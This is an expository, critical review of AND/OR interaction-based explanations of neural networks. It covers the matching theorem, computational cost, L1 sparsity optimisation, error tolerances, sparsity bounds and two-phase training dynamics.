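Equal sharing also explains why the Shapley-Taylor index can fail on masked inputs. Suppose a model outputs 3 when all three of its variables are visible and 0 otherwise. If the index allows sets of up to two variables, it splits the output of 3 equally, assigning 1 to each of the three pairs. The total is correct for the full input, but when only two variables are visible, the index predicts 1 while the model outputs 0.

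### Exact matching works for any function

The proof of the matching theorem uses only the signs in the formula. It never uses how the outputs came about, so it holds for any table that has one number for each masked state. Take the first eight digits of the mathematical constant e, which are 2, 7, 1, 8, 2, 8, 1 and 8, and assign them to the states of a three-variable input:

| Visible variables | Output | AND effect of that set |
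|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 |
| x1 | 7 | 5 |
| x2 | 1 | −1 |
| x3 | 8 | 6 |
| x1, x2 | 2 | −4 |
| x1, x3 | 8 | −5 |
| x2, x3 | 1 | −6 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 8 | 11 |

When x1 and x3 are visible, the effects that apply are 2, 5, 6 and −5, which add up to the required 8. The sums for the other rows also match. These matches do not show that the digits of e contain an interaction between x1 and x3.

The theorem also applies to an untrained neural network. Ren and colleagues extracted interactions from networks whose parameters were still random and found mainly interactions of medium order. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN* (2024) assumes that such interactions are random noise with the same spread for every set of variables. Under that assumption, medium orders would dominate because they contain the most sets. For example, ten variables form 252 sets of five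 but only ten sets of one. A full list of these noise interactions would still match the untrained network's outputs exactly.

Changing the baseline values does not affect the match. It changes the masked outputs and the effects, but the new effects match the new outputs exactly. This allowed Ren and colleagues, in 2023, to adjust the baseline values to make the effects sparser without introducing a matching error. For the same reason, an exact match is no evidence that the researcher chose good baseline values.

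Some of the Shanghai papers claim more than the theorem supports. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* calls it a "strong theorem" that lets researchers treat interactions roughly as patterns of inference in the network. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* claims only a partial guarantee, but even that is too much if it rests on matching alone, because by the same reasoning interactions that match the digits of e would also be patterns of inference. That paper's appendix also presents the theorem as a result about a "well-trained DNN", although the proof doesn't require any training.

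Functions differ in the size of their effects. The toy model has two non-zero effects out of a possible eight, while the digits of e give all eight. If someone filled a table with independent random numbers from a continuous range, the probability that any effect would be exactly zero is zero. A trained network whose effects are mostly close to zero therefore has a property that most functions lack. In the 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues prove that all 2^n effects together match exactly, but their evidence that a small number usually come close is experimental.

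Noise makes a sparse exact match harder to obtain. If the masked outputs contain independent random errors of typical size σ, the error in an effect of order m is typically √(2^m) times σ, which is 2σ for a pair and 32σ for a set of ten. Ren and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper on training that small noise in the output can considerably change the extracted interactions, especially high-order ones. An exact explanation has to reproduce this noise along with what the network has learned, which is one reason to allow a small tolerance.

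### The cost of running every masked state

Matching the model's output exactly on every state requires running the model on every state, so each additional variable doubles the number of runs. The times below assume an illustrative speed of 100 runs per second.

| Input variables | Model runs for one input | Time at 100 runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours |
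| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 124 days |

Zhang and colleagues analysed 1,000 images with only ten variables each, which still comes to about a million runs for every image network they studied.

Calculating the effects afterwards can also take a lot of computation. Li and Zhang describe the calculation as multiplying the list of outputs by a table of signs with 2^n rows and 2^n columns, which for 20 variables would have more than a trillion entries. The recursive property makes this much faster because a computer can process one variable at a time. For 20 variables, that takes about ten million subtractions, so the model runs are probably the bigger obstacle.

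Computing only the interactions that involve few variables takes few runs of the network. The AND effect of a pair depends on four outputs, regardless of the number of other variables. With 30 variables, the effects of all single variables and pairs require only 466 runs. But an explanation that stops at pairs is guaranteed to match the network's output only when at most two variables are visible, and most masked states have many more.

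The usual solution is to use about ten variables and make each one larger. For the legal study, two senior experts chose ten phrases from each case, such as "with an axe". Treating this phrase as one variable keeps the number of runs manageable, but the explanation cannot show whether "axe" alone would have had the same effect. Other methods keep more variables and estimate the effects from a sample of masked states, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match the network's output on every masked state.

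## How is a sparse explanation found, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Many different lists of AND and OR interactions reproduce a network's outputs exactly, and most of them are far too long to read. Quanshi Zhang's group uses the following procedure to look for a short one:

1. Choose the input variables and their baseline values.
2. Run the network on every masked state.
3. Split each output into an AND part and an OR part, in the way that makes the sum of absolute effects as small as possible.
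4. Allow a small error on each masked state.
5. Keep the interactions with large effects and discard the rest.

The explanation matches the network's outputs exactly until the researchers allow an error, which has a fixed limit. The error from discarding interactions has no fixed limit, so they have to measure it afterwards. With ten variables, the computation usually takes 35 to 40 seconds per input, according to *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*.

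### Choosing variables and baseline values

Researchers have used different rules to pick ten variables. For images, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* divides the features in an early layer into an 8 × 8 grid and picks ten patches at random from the central 36. Zhang and colleagues use a coarser grid and pick the ten blocks that the network responds to most strongly. For text, the 2025 paper picks ten words at random, leaving out punctuation and very common words, while the 2026 paper uses phrases that people selected.

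The researchers leave the rest of the input visible in every masked state, which can make the relations among the chosen variables look simpler than they are. For example, suppose x3 is not one of the chosen variables in the toy model v = x1 + 2·x2·x3. With x3 always visible, the output is x1 + 2·x2, so the explanation gives x2 an effect of 2 on its own, without showing that this effect depends on x3.

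Adjusting the baseline values can also shorten the list without affecting the exact match. Ren and colleagues let each baseline value differ from its variable's average by at most 0.01 times the variable's variance. On 20 inputs from the TV news data, the adjusted values usually produced fewer strong interactions than the averages did.

This adjustment needs a limit, because the shortest explanation comes from setting every baseline value equal to the input's actual value. Masking then changes nothing, every interaction has an effect of zero, and the constant v(∅) matches all 2^n outputs perfectly without explaining any of them. The limit that Ren and colleagues chose prevents this in most cases, but its strictness depends on the units of measurement. A baseline value can move by a hundredth of a standard deviation when the variable's standard deviation is 1, but by a full standard deviation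 when it is 100.

### Minimising the sum of absolute effects

Once the masked outputs are available, a computer adjusts the 2^n values of γ_T, which determine how each output divides between the AND part and the OR part, to

minimise Σ ( |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| ), summed over every subset S of N.

Li and Zhang usually start with every γ_T at zero, which splits each output equally between AND and OR interactions. For the toy model, this produces AND effects of 0.5 and 1 and OR effects of 0.5, 1, 1 and −1, with an absolute sum of 5. Assigning the whole output to AND interactions leaves effects of 1 and 2, which sum to 3. No exact explanation can have a smaller absolute sum, because every interaction applies to the full input, where the effects must add up to v(N) − v(∅) = 3.

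This objective has changed little since 2023. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* applies it to prompts for language models, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) uses it but leaves the empty set out of the sum. Under Li and Zhang's definitions, this omission doesn't change the other effects, because a constant can move from the AND part to the OR part without altering them.

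A sparse explanation has few non-zero effects. Ren and colleagues began with the count of these effects, known as the L0 norm, but found it difficult to optimise directly, so they minimised the sum of the effects instead. The count changes only when an effect reaches or leaves zero, so it gives almost no guidance to a computer making small adjustments. Trying every possible short list is also impractical, because there are more than 10^47 ways to choose 20 interactions from 2,048.

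The sum of absolute values, or L1 norm, changes with small adjustments. It is also convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a dip above the lowest value. Statisticians use it for the same reason in the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero.

Minimising the sum of squared effects would also be easy, but it rarely produces zeros. Reducing an effect from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the sum of absolute effects by as much as reducing another from 1 to 0.99. With squares, the first reduction would lower the sum by about 66 times less than the second, so small effects would tend to stay nonzero.

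The L1 norm is still an imperfect substitute for a count. It is good at eliminating effects that cancel each other, but when all the effects have the same sign, a longer list may have the same sum as a shorter one. The model v = x1 + 3·x2 is about as simple as a model can be, and these three explanations all reproduce it exactly:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|
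| Effect of x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect of x2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| AND effect of x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR effect of x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-zero effects | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute effects | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three have the lowest possible sum, so the computer could return any of them. Two of the three contain interactions between variables that the model simply adds together.

### What OR interactions save

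OR interactions help most when the network treats many variables as substitutes. Suppose a content filter adds 1 to its output if any of ten banned words is present. One OR interaction with an effect of 1 describes this completely. An explanation with only AND interactions needs 1,023 of them, with an effect of +1 for every odd-sized set of words and −1 for every even-sized set. The absolute effects sum to 1 in the first explanation and 1,023 in the second, so minimising this sum selects the OR interaction.

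Researchers also can't shorten the AND list by dropping the larger sets. If they kept only the ten single words and the 45 pairs, the prediction would be correct with one or two words visible, but it would be 0 with three and −35 with all ten, when the filter's actual contribution is 1.

Allowing OR interactions shortens an explanation less when the OR relation involves few variables. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example function of five variables, with three AND terms and one OR term between two variables. Explaining it takes four interactions when both AND and OR are allowed, compared with six when only AND is.

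### Why allow an error on each masked state?

An exact explanation must reproduce the noise in the outputs, which grows by a factor of √(2^m) in the effect of m variables. Chen and colleagues prove this by adding up the variances of the 2^m outputs that the effect combines, since the plus and minus signs don't affect a variance. With ten variables, noise of 0.1 in the outputs becomes noise of 3.2 in the tenth-order effect, which could easily be mistaken for a major interaction. Noise also makes the list of effects longer. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 creates AND effects among ten variables with an expected absolute sum of about 54.

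In practice, "noise" here means whatever small variation a short list of interactions fails to capture. The word is slightly misleading, because a trained network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same masked input, so repeating the run would not average the noise away. Chen and colleagues describe it as small signals that "cannot be modeled as AND-OR interactions". Taken literally, that contradicts the matching theorem, which covers any set of outputs. AND and OR interactions can reproduce these signals, but not with a short list.

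To remove it, the researchers subtract an adjustable error δ_T from each output before splitting it. The two parts become ½(v(T) − δ_T) + γ_T and ½(v(T) − δ_T) − γ_T, as in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which uses interactions to study fine-tuning. The researchers adjust the errors and the split together. If an error exceeds its limit, Chen and colleagues reset it to the limit.

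The limits and the thresholds for calling an effect salient differ between papers. In this table, "gap" means the absolute difference between the output on the full input and the output on the fully masked input.

| Paper | Largest error on a masked state | Salience threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang | 5% of this input's gap | Effects not close to zero |
| Chen and colleagues | 2% of this input's gap | 5% of the largest effect |
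| *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* | 2% of the average gap | 2% of the average gap |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2% of the average gap | 2% of the average gap |

Basing the allowed error on the average gap instead of each input's own gap matters more than lowering the percentage from 5 to 2. Suppose the average gap is 4. For an input with a gap of 10, Li and Zhang's older rule allows an error of 0.5, about six times the 0.08 allowed by Zhang and colleagues' newer rule. For an input with a gap of 0.1, the older rule allows 0.005 and the newer one 0.08. If all the outputs for that input lie between 0 and 0.1, a constant prediction of 0.05 is within 0.08 of every output, so an explanation with no interactions would pass the newer rule.

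A tolerance also shrinks effects that have nothing to do with noise. If unmasking a variable raises the output from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.02, the computation will return an effect of 0.98 instead of the true effect of 1, because 0.98 is within the limit and has a smaller absolute value. This distortion is minor, but it occurs even when the model has no noise.

### Discarding the small effects

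The limit on the error applies to the complete list of interactions, which has 2,048 effects for ten variables, but not to the short list. Discarding an interaction introduces an error on every masked state where it applies, and the total error on a state is the sum of the discarded effects that apply there.

Effects that are negligible individually can add up to a large error. If 900 discarded effects of 0.01 apply to the same state and all are positive, the prediction is too low by 9. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the typical error is only about 0.3. The size of the largest discarded effect is a poor predictor of which will happen.

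Discarded OR effects cause errors on more states than discarded AND effects. With five of ten variables visible, only 31 of the 1,023 possible AND interactions apply, compared with 992 of the possible OR interactions. Since most OR interactions apply almost everywhere, discarding many of them shifts most predictions by a similar amount. A constant can correct much of this shift. For each input, Zhang and colleagues add one to their shortened explanation, equal to the average shortfall in its predictions across that input's masked states. The correction is sensible, but it adds a term that does not correspond to any interaction.

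The earlier work by Ren and colleagues shortens the list without changing any of the effects that remain. It starts with all 2^n dividends and repeatedly removes the interaction whose removal least increases the squared error over all masked states. Refitting the remaining effects would be more accurate. If we remove the joint effect of x2 and x3 from the toy model, the explanation predicts x1, with a mean squared error of 1. Refitting the remaining terms gives a constant of −0.5 and an effect of 1 for each variable, which reduces the error to 0.25.

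However, the refitted explanation gives x2 and x3 separate effects that the model does not have. Ren and colleagues kept the dividends for a similar reason. Dividends satisfy several axioms from game theory, including symmetry (variables with the same role have the same effects) and the dummy axiom (a variable that always adds the same amount has no interactions with others). An effect chosen only to reduce the error may satisfy neither.

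### Checking the short list

A short list can appear more or less accurate depending on which masked states the researchers check. The ratio R, the 2023 paper's measure of how much of the output an explanation covers, reached 98.1 percent for one image of a handwritten 4. But R is calculated only on the full, unmasked input, where the effects left out of the explanation can cancel each other.

Discarding even very small effects can cause a large error that R doesn't reflect in this way. Suppose the discarded AND effects are +0.01 for each of the 511 non-empty sets that leave out x1, and −0.01 for each of the same sets with x1 added. They cancel on the full input, so R is 100 percent. Masking only x1 removes all the negative effects, so the prediction is then wrong by 5.11.

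Zhang and colleagues use a better measure, R², which is the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions account for. They keep the 100 interactions with the largest absolute effects on each input and use them to predict the output on every masked state. R² averages 0.997 across models, so a typical error is about 5 percent of the standard deviation of the outputs on an input. The calculation compares each output with the average for the same input, so large differences between inputs cannot inflate the score.

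This is good evidence that 100 interactions are enough for most masked states, but 100 is more than the average number of salient interactions in any of the models, so the result would probably be somewhat lower for the salient interactions alone. R² also averages over states, so it can be high despite a serious error on one of them. With 1,024 states per input, an explanation that was perfect on 1,023 of them and wrong by 1.75 standard deviations on the last could still score 0.997. That last state could be the full input, which is usually the one people most want explained.

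Chen and colleagues came closer to a state-by-state check. For sentences of 15 tokens, they treated every token as a variable and compared the salient interactions' predictions with the outputs of BERT, a language model, on all 32,768 masked states. They plotted the errors across the range of outputs instead of reporting only an average, and concluded that the salient interactions fit well. A user who needs a guarantee would also want the largest error, which can be calculated from the same results without running the network again.

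### Different runs, different explanations

OR interactions and adjustable baselines both make shorter explanations possible, but the explanation is then no longer unique. Even with fixed baselines, many lists of AND and OR interactions match the outputs exactly. Changing the baselines gives a different set of outputs, which has its own exact lists.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the starting values of γ_T matter by extracting interactions twice from the same BERT model and the same movie-review sentence, changing only those values. They kept the 100 strongest AND interactions and the 100 strongest OR interactions from each run, and only 21 percent were common to both runs. If the sentence had ten variables, two random selections of 100 sets would share about 10 percent. In the paper's example, even the five strongest interactions differ between runs, so the differences are not limited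 to the many weak, easily replaced interactions that the top 100 may include.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to separate local minima with similar sums. That can't be quite right, because the objective as they write it is convex, and all local minima of a convex function have the same value. Either the search stopped before it reached the lowest sum, or many explanations share that sum, as in the example of x1 + 3·x2. The second possibility is more troubling because a longer search would not fix it. The matching test would not reveal either problem, because every split matches exactly, including one from a search that stopped too early.

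The same freedom weakens the argument that Ren and colleagues made for dividends in 2023. Later papers still apply the dividend formula to each part of the output, but they choose the parts by optimization. Li and Zhang point out that choosing the best split is equivalent to choosing all the effects directly, subject to the matching requirement. Zhang and colleagues write their objective directly in terms of the effects. The effects are therefore much closer than the formula suggests to the "automatically optimized" ones that Ren and colleagues distrusted.

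One remedy is to look for interactions that several networks share. Chen and colleagues extract explanations from two or more networks trained for the same task, and for each set of variables they penalise mainly the largest absolute effect among the networks. If one network has a strong interaction, including the same interaction in the others adds little to the penalty. A smaller penalty on all the effects prevents the method from replacing a few strong interactions with many weak ones.

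The researchers tested joint extraction on three pairs of networks: two sizes of BERT, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and two image classifiers. The paired networks shared more interactions than they did with separate extraction, but the explanations were slightly less sparse. Some of that agreement is inevitable because the method rewards it. The method also makes each network's explanation depend on which other network it is paired with.

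## How sparse are the interactions in real networks, and why?

In trained networks, an input with ten variables usually has between ten and eighty salient interactions, out of about 2,000 possible ones. Zhang and colleagues reported this in August 2026 for image classifiers, a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their explanation builds on a theorem that Ren and colleagues published in 2024. Both groups argue that a network needs few interactions if its average output changes steadily as more of the input becomes visible. Both arguments also depend on how much positive and negative effects cancel out, which the researchers had to measure because they could not derive it.

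### Ten to eighty interactions per input

In the 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tested four image classifiers (VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet) on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category. They tested language models (five sizes of Qwen2.5, several smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4) on 100 sentences about subjects such as monetary policy and public health. They also tested PointNet, a shape network, on 100 motorbikes. Each motorbike had nine variables, and every other input had ten.

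For each model, the researchers averaged the number of salient interactions over all inputs. The lowest average was 10.2 and the highest was 79.1, which is just under 4 percent of the 2,048 candidates for ten variables. (PointNet has half as many candidates.)

Sparsity changed little with model size, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that it is not a by-product of network size. The size of the variables may not matter much either, since Ren and colleagues had already found sparse interactions on handwritten digits with image regions 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. Neither comparison shows how the number of non-negligible interactions grows with the number of variables, which matters for long documents.

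The extraction procedure is designed to find a short explanation, so some sparsity is expected. But it could not guarantee that a short explanation would fit as well as the R² of 0.997 indicates. With ten variables, the 100 strongest interactions and a constant approximate 1,024 outputs, although a reader also has to know which 100 of the 2,048 candidates to use.

A rough calculation shows that this would almost never happen with arbitrary outputs. If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers from a normal distribution, any 100 interactions chosen in advance would account for about 10 percent of the variation, even with their effects refitted to the data. Choosing the best 100 after seeing the outputs would help, but even the best of the roughly 10^172 possible choices would almost never reach an R² above 0.7. The networks' outputs are therefore far more regular than random numbers.

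The networks may mostly add up separate contributions from their ten variables, in which case eleven numbers, one per variable plus a constant, could already give a high R². The natural comparison is an ordinary regression on the ten variables and their 45 pairs, which has 56 terms including the constant. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the R² of 0.997 comes from interactions among three or more variables.

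### The 2024 theorem

Ren and colleagues wanted to show that sparsity follows from the way a network responds to masking, whatever its architecture. Their theorem covers AND interactions and works with averages. Write ū(m) for the average of v(T) − v(∅) over all masked states with m visible variables. The theorem has three conditions:

1. No interaction has more than M variables, where M is less than n.
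2. ū(m) never falls as m rises.
3. The average does not fall too fast under masking. For some constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ is at most m.

The paper defends each condition on practical grounds. An interaction among 100 variables would disappear if any one of them were masked, and Ren and colleagues regard such a complex interaction as overfitting, or learning quirks of the training data. A good classifier should become more confident, on average, as it sees more of the input. Its confidence should not collapse when some of the input is missing, because objects in photographs are often partly hidden.

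The constant p describes how steeply the average falls. An input with half its variables visible keeps at least half of the average output if p is 1, and at least a quarter if p is 2. In the toy model v = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the averages for m = 1, 2 and 3 visible variables are 1/3, 4/3 and 3. These equal m²/3, so p is 2.

The proof goes from these averages to a limit on the number of interactions:

1. Let A(k) be the sum of the effects of all interactions of order k. If we choose m visible variables at random, a given set of k variables is entirely visible with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from n. The average output ū(m) is therefore the sum of A(k)·C(m,k)/C(n,k) over all orders k.
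2. The second and third conditions keep this average between 0 and m^p · ū(1).
3. Solving for the totals gives A(k) a size of roughly n^(p+δ) · ū(1), where δ is a correction that depends on how the totals of different orders combine.
4. Let η(k) be A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute effects of order k. It is 1 if all the effects are positive and close to 0 if positive and negative effects nearly cancel. The absolute effects then sum to |A(k)|/|η(k)|.
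5. If R(k) of these effects are at least as large as the salience threshold τ, together they amount to at least τ·R(k). So R(k) can be no larger than |A(k)|/(τ·|η(k)|).

The resulting bound on the number of salient interactions of each order grows roughly as n^(p+δ)/(τ·|η(k)|). The numerator grows much more slowly than the number of possible AND interactions. With an exponent of 1.2, going from 10 variables to 30 raises the numerator from about 16 to 59, while the number of possible AND interactions rises from 1,024 to more than a billion.

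Two later papers cite the same theorem but disagree about the exponent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, give a usual range of 0.9 to 1.2, while Ren and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on training, give 1.9 to 2.2. For ten variables, raising 10 to these exponents gives 8 to 16 for the first range and 79 to 158 for the second, before the other factors in the bound are applied.

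### Why the conditions are not enough

The theorem depends more on the cancellation term than its wording suggests. Dividing |A(k)| by |η(k)| gives back the sum of the absolute effects. With a measured η(k), step 5 therefore establishes only what is true of any list of numbers, for example that absolute values summing to 10 cannot include more than 100 values of 0.1. The three conditions matter only if they keep the totals A(k) small, which they do not always do.

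Consider a model with ten variables whose output is almost equal to the number of visible variables:

| Visible variables | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.95 | 2.05 | 2.95 | 4.05 | 5 | 5.95 | 7.05 | 7.95 | 9.05 | 10 |

This model meets all three conditions, with M = 9 and p of about 1.11. All its interactions of the same order have the same effect, so they don't cancel each other. But 977 of its 1,023 non-empty AND interactions exceed 5 percent of the largest effect in magnitude, even though the model does little more than count. Sets of eight variables have an effect of 6.25, and sets of nine have an effect of −6.25.

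This happens because high-order effects magnify the deviations of 0.05. The totals of neighbouring orders then mostly cancel, with the effects of order six summing to 577.5 and those of order seven to −540. The theorem allows for this with a larger δ, but when δ is large, the bound hardly limits the number of interactions.

A small tolerance solves the problem, because an explanation that gives each variable an effect of 1 is within 0.05 of every output. When Ren and colleagues counted interactions in real networks, they allowed errors of up to 4 percent of the gap between the full and fully masked outputs, which would be 0.4 in this example. Their counts therefore benefited from a tolerance that the theorem does not include.

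The conditions are also stricter than sparsity requires. A model that outputs 2 when x2 and x3 are both visible, and 0 otherwise, has a single interaction. Its average output with one visible variable is zero, so it fails the third condition for every value of p.

### The first tests on language models

Ren and colleagues tested the theorem on three language models that are now several generations old. They chose ten words as variables from each of 1,000 passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They counted only AND interactions and used their usual salience threshold of 5 percent of the largest effect.

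| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs whose average output never fell as more became visible | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Salient interactions on those inputs | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Salient interactions on the other inputs | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |
| Average value of p | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Average bound from the theorem | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |

The second condition seems related to sparsity, since inputs that broke it had about 1.5 to 2 times as many salient interactions. But these inputs still had far fewer than 1,024, so the condition can't fully explain the sparsity.

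The percentages in the first row are probably higher than they would be for ordinary text. Ren and colleagues discarded inputs for which the model predicted a common word such as "the", or for which the full input raised the output by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. An output that barely rises between the fully masked and fully visible input is more likely to decrease at some point along the way.

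The bounds are about six or seven times the actual counts. They vary widely between inputs, with a standard deviation of 189 for OPT-1.3B. An average bound of 293 is still more than a quarter of all possible interactions. A small network trained on the TV news data gave similar results, with 54 salient interactions and a bound of 229.

The first condition contributed almost nothing to these tests because the researchers set M to 9 for inputs with ten variables, which excludes only the interaction among all ten. They presented separate evidence that high-order effects were usually close to zero in the three language models, but did not use it to choose a lower M. With M = 3, for example, the condition alone would leave at most 175 non-empty interactions.

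### Monotonicity and smoothness

The 2026 version drops the limit on order and the power p. Zhang and colleagues keep the requirement that the average output should rise as more variables become visible, which they call monotonicity, and add a smoothness criterion. They scale the output so that it is 0 for the fully masked input and no more than 1 for the full input. If v̄(k) is the average output with k visible variables, smoothness means that

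|v̄(k+2) − 2·v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. The expression on the left is the change in the average gain from one additional variable to the next. With ten variables and C = 1, an average gain of 0.1 could be followed by one of 0.2 but not 0.3.

This version also includes the tolerance ε and allows both AND and OR interactions. For a given sequence of averages, the researchers look for order totals that reproduce every average to within ε. M now stands for the smallest possible sum of the absolute values of these totals, not for a maximum order. The bound on the number of salient interactions is

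U = M/(η·ε),

where η is the sum of the absolute order totals divided by the sum of all the absolute effects. Dividing M by η converts order totals into individual effects, and dividing by ε gives the largest number of those effects that could exceed the tolerance. This works as an upper bound only if the extracted explanation attains the minimum M. An explanation with larger totals could contain more salient interactions.

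For an output that rises from 0 to 1, M has to be about 1 or more. The average η was 0.376 for the language models and 0.247 for the image classifiers. With M = 1 and ε = 0.02, these averages give bounds of 133 and 202 salient interactions, compared with at most 79 in practice. An η of 0.1 would give a bound of 500. In the study, η exceeded 0.1 on more than 96.6 percent of the language models' inputs and 86.9 percent of the image classifiers' inputs, so the bound is rather weak for up to about 13 percent of the images.

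To see how large M usually is, Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 random sequences of averages for each combination of n, C and ε, all meeting the two criteria, and reported the 95th percentile of M. They compare the results directly with the 2^(n+1) candidate interactions, but they define M as a sum of effects, which becomes a count only after division by η·ε. The paper doesn't make clear whether the reported values already include the division by ε, so they can't safely be read as numbers of interactions. The results are also numerical estimates that depend on the sampling, because real networks may not produce sequences with the same frequencies as a random generator.

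Averages also hide differences between masked states with the same number of visible variables. Suppose a model adds 1 for each of ten visible variables and also has an AND interaction for each of the 252 sets of five, with an effect of +1 for half of them and −1 for the others. The extra effects cancel in every average, so the averages are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, as smooth and monotonic as possible. But the AND explanation has 262 interactions instead of ten. The difference appears only in η, which drops from 1 to 0.04.

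According to the theory, then, networks have sparse interactions if their average outputs rise smoothly and their effects don't cancel too much, but both conditions are themselves empirical claims. Zhang and colleagues say that the first condition holds for the majority of inputs, which is vaguer than the percentages in the 2024 paper. They also say that they did not derive the distribution of η. Since η depends on the extracted effects, anyone who wants the bound for a particular input must first extract its interactions, and could then count them directly.

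### When sparsity fails

Ren and colleagues list several kinds of function whose AND interactions are not sparse. Allowing a tolerance can largely fix the problem for noisy outputs, and adding OR interactions can largely fix it for OR relations among many variables, but the other kinds are harder to avoid.

Periodic outputs are one example. Suppose a model outputs the sine of the number of visible variables, in radians. The output rises to 0.91 with two visible variables, falls to −0.96 with five, and rises again, so it is not monotonic. With ten variables, all 1,023 non-empty AND interactions have effects greater than 5 percent of the largest effect. The interaction of all ten variables has an effect of 0.63, not much smaller than the 0.84 for each variable alone.

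Tasks that depend on every variable can also fail. The paper's example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Ren and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 1,000 random strings of ten digits until it classified all of them correctly. They measured values of p from 9.9 to 19.7, compared with a little over 1 for the language models. Even 10^9.9 is about 8 billion, far more than the network's 1,024 possible interactions, so the theorem places no useful limit on their number.

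A function can depend on every variable and still be sparse. For example, an alarm that sounds only when all ten switches are on depends on every switch, but a single AND interaction describes it. Parity needs many such interactions because changing any one digit reverses the answer, whatever the other digits are.

Ren and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes from the task, because many real tasks require a network to cope with partly hidden inputs. This is plausible for recognising objects in photographs. It is less clear whether it also applies to a language model checking a proof or running a long calculation, where one missing symbol can change the answer. Neither study tested such inputs specifically.

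### Untrained, trained and overfitted networks

If networks learn sparsity, their interactions should be less sparse before training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tracked interactions during training in image classifiers, text classifiers and a network for three-dimensional shapes. They trained each network for 512 epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded the combined strength of the salient interactions of each order.

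In the first phase of training, the medium-order interactions that dominate untrained networks weakened, as did high-order ones, while low-order ones strengthened. By the end of this phase, the networks relied mainly on the simplest interactions. In the second phase, they gradually acquired interactions of increasingly high order. The gap between training error and test error, a standard sign of overfitting, began to widen at about the start of the second phase.

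That last result is a little weaker than it sounds, because the researchers defined the boundary between the phases as the epoch at which the gap began to widen. Independently of that definition, they observed that most networks had mainly low-order interactions just before that epoch. Test accuracy also kept improving in the second phase, so some of the more complex interactions, or further improvements to the simple ones, must have been useful.

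An experiment with deliberately wrong labels gave more direct evidence that high-order interactions accompany overfitting. The researchers mislabelled 0.17 percent of the training images, and a network can match those labels only by memorising the images. The networks used interactions of much higher order on these images than on normally labelled ones.

Ren and colleagues model the two phases mathematically. They treat training as fitting a final set of interactions while random noise in the network's parameters gradually diminishes. Noise affects larger sets of variables more, so the fit includes a penalty on each interaction's squared effect that doubles with every additional variable. The penalty for a set of ten variables is 512 times the penalty for a single variable. While the noise is strong, only low-order interactions improve the fit enough to outweigh their penalty. As the noise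 weakens, higher-order interactions do too. In their account, the first phase removes the random interactions that the network started with.

The predicted distributions matched the observed ones well in image, text and shape networks. But the researchers took the final interactions from the trained network, so the theory had to predict only how the distributions changed between a known start and a known end. They also adjusted one parameter, the noise level, to give the best match at each epoch.

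The 2026 study found the same two phases in a VGG-16 network trained for 256 epochs. After eight epochs, its interactions were mainly of orders one and two. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* describes a similar pattern in language models during fine-tuning. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, fine-tuning mostly removed interactions, many of them high-order ones whose positive and negative effects cancelled. Further training added new interactions of the same kind, as the gap between training and test error grew.

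These experiments compare the orders of interactions more than their number. The later two-phase studies normalise interaction strengths at each epoch, so a shift towards low orders need not mean that fewer interactions are salient. An untrained network could have few salient interactions even if they are of medium order.

The 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues implies that untrained networks are not sparse, but only because it assumes that their effects are normally distributed noise with equal variance. With ten variables, roughly 880 of the 1,023 effects would then exceed 5 percent of the largest. Ren and colleagues instead assume noise in the outputs, which makes the variance of the effects grow with the number of variables in a set and moves the peak in total strength from sets of five to sets of six. Real untrained networks may not fit either assumption, because masking one more variable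 usually changes their output only slightly.

A direct control would be to run the same extraction on functions that have learned nothing, and report the number of salient interactions and the R² of the top 100. None of the sparsity experiments described here includes this control, although other researchers may have run it. Independent random outputs would be an easy control to pass, because their R² can't exceed about 0.7. Untrained networks or random functions whose outputs rise smoothly on average would be a better test. The 2026 theory suggests that some of these functions would have sparse interactions too, since neither of its two criteria involves learning. If they did, sparsity in a trained network would mainly be evidence that its output responds smoothly to masking, and much weaker evidence that it has learned a small set of patterns.

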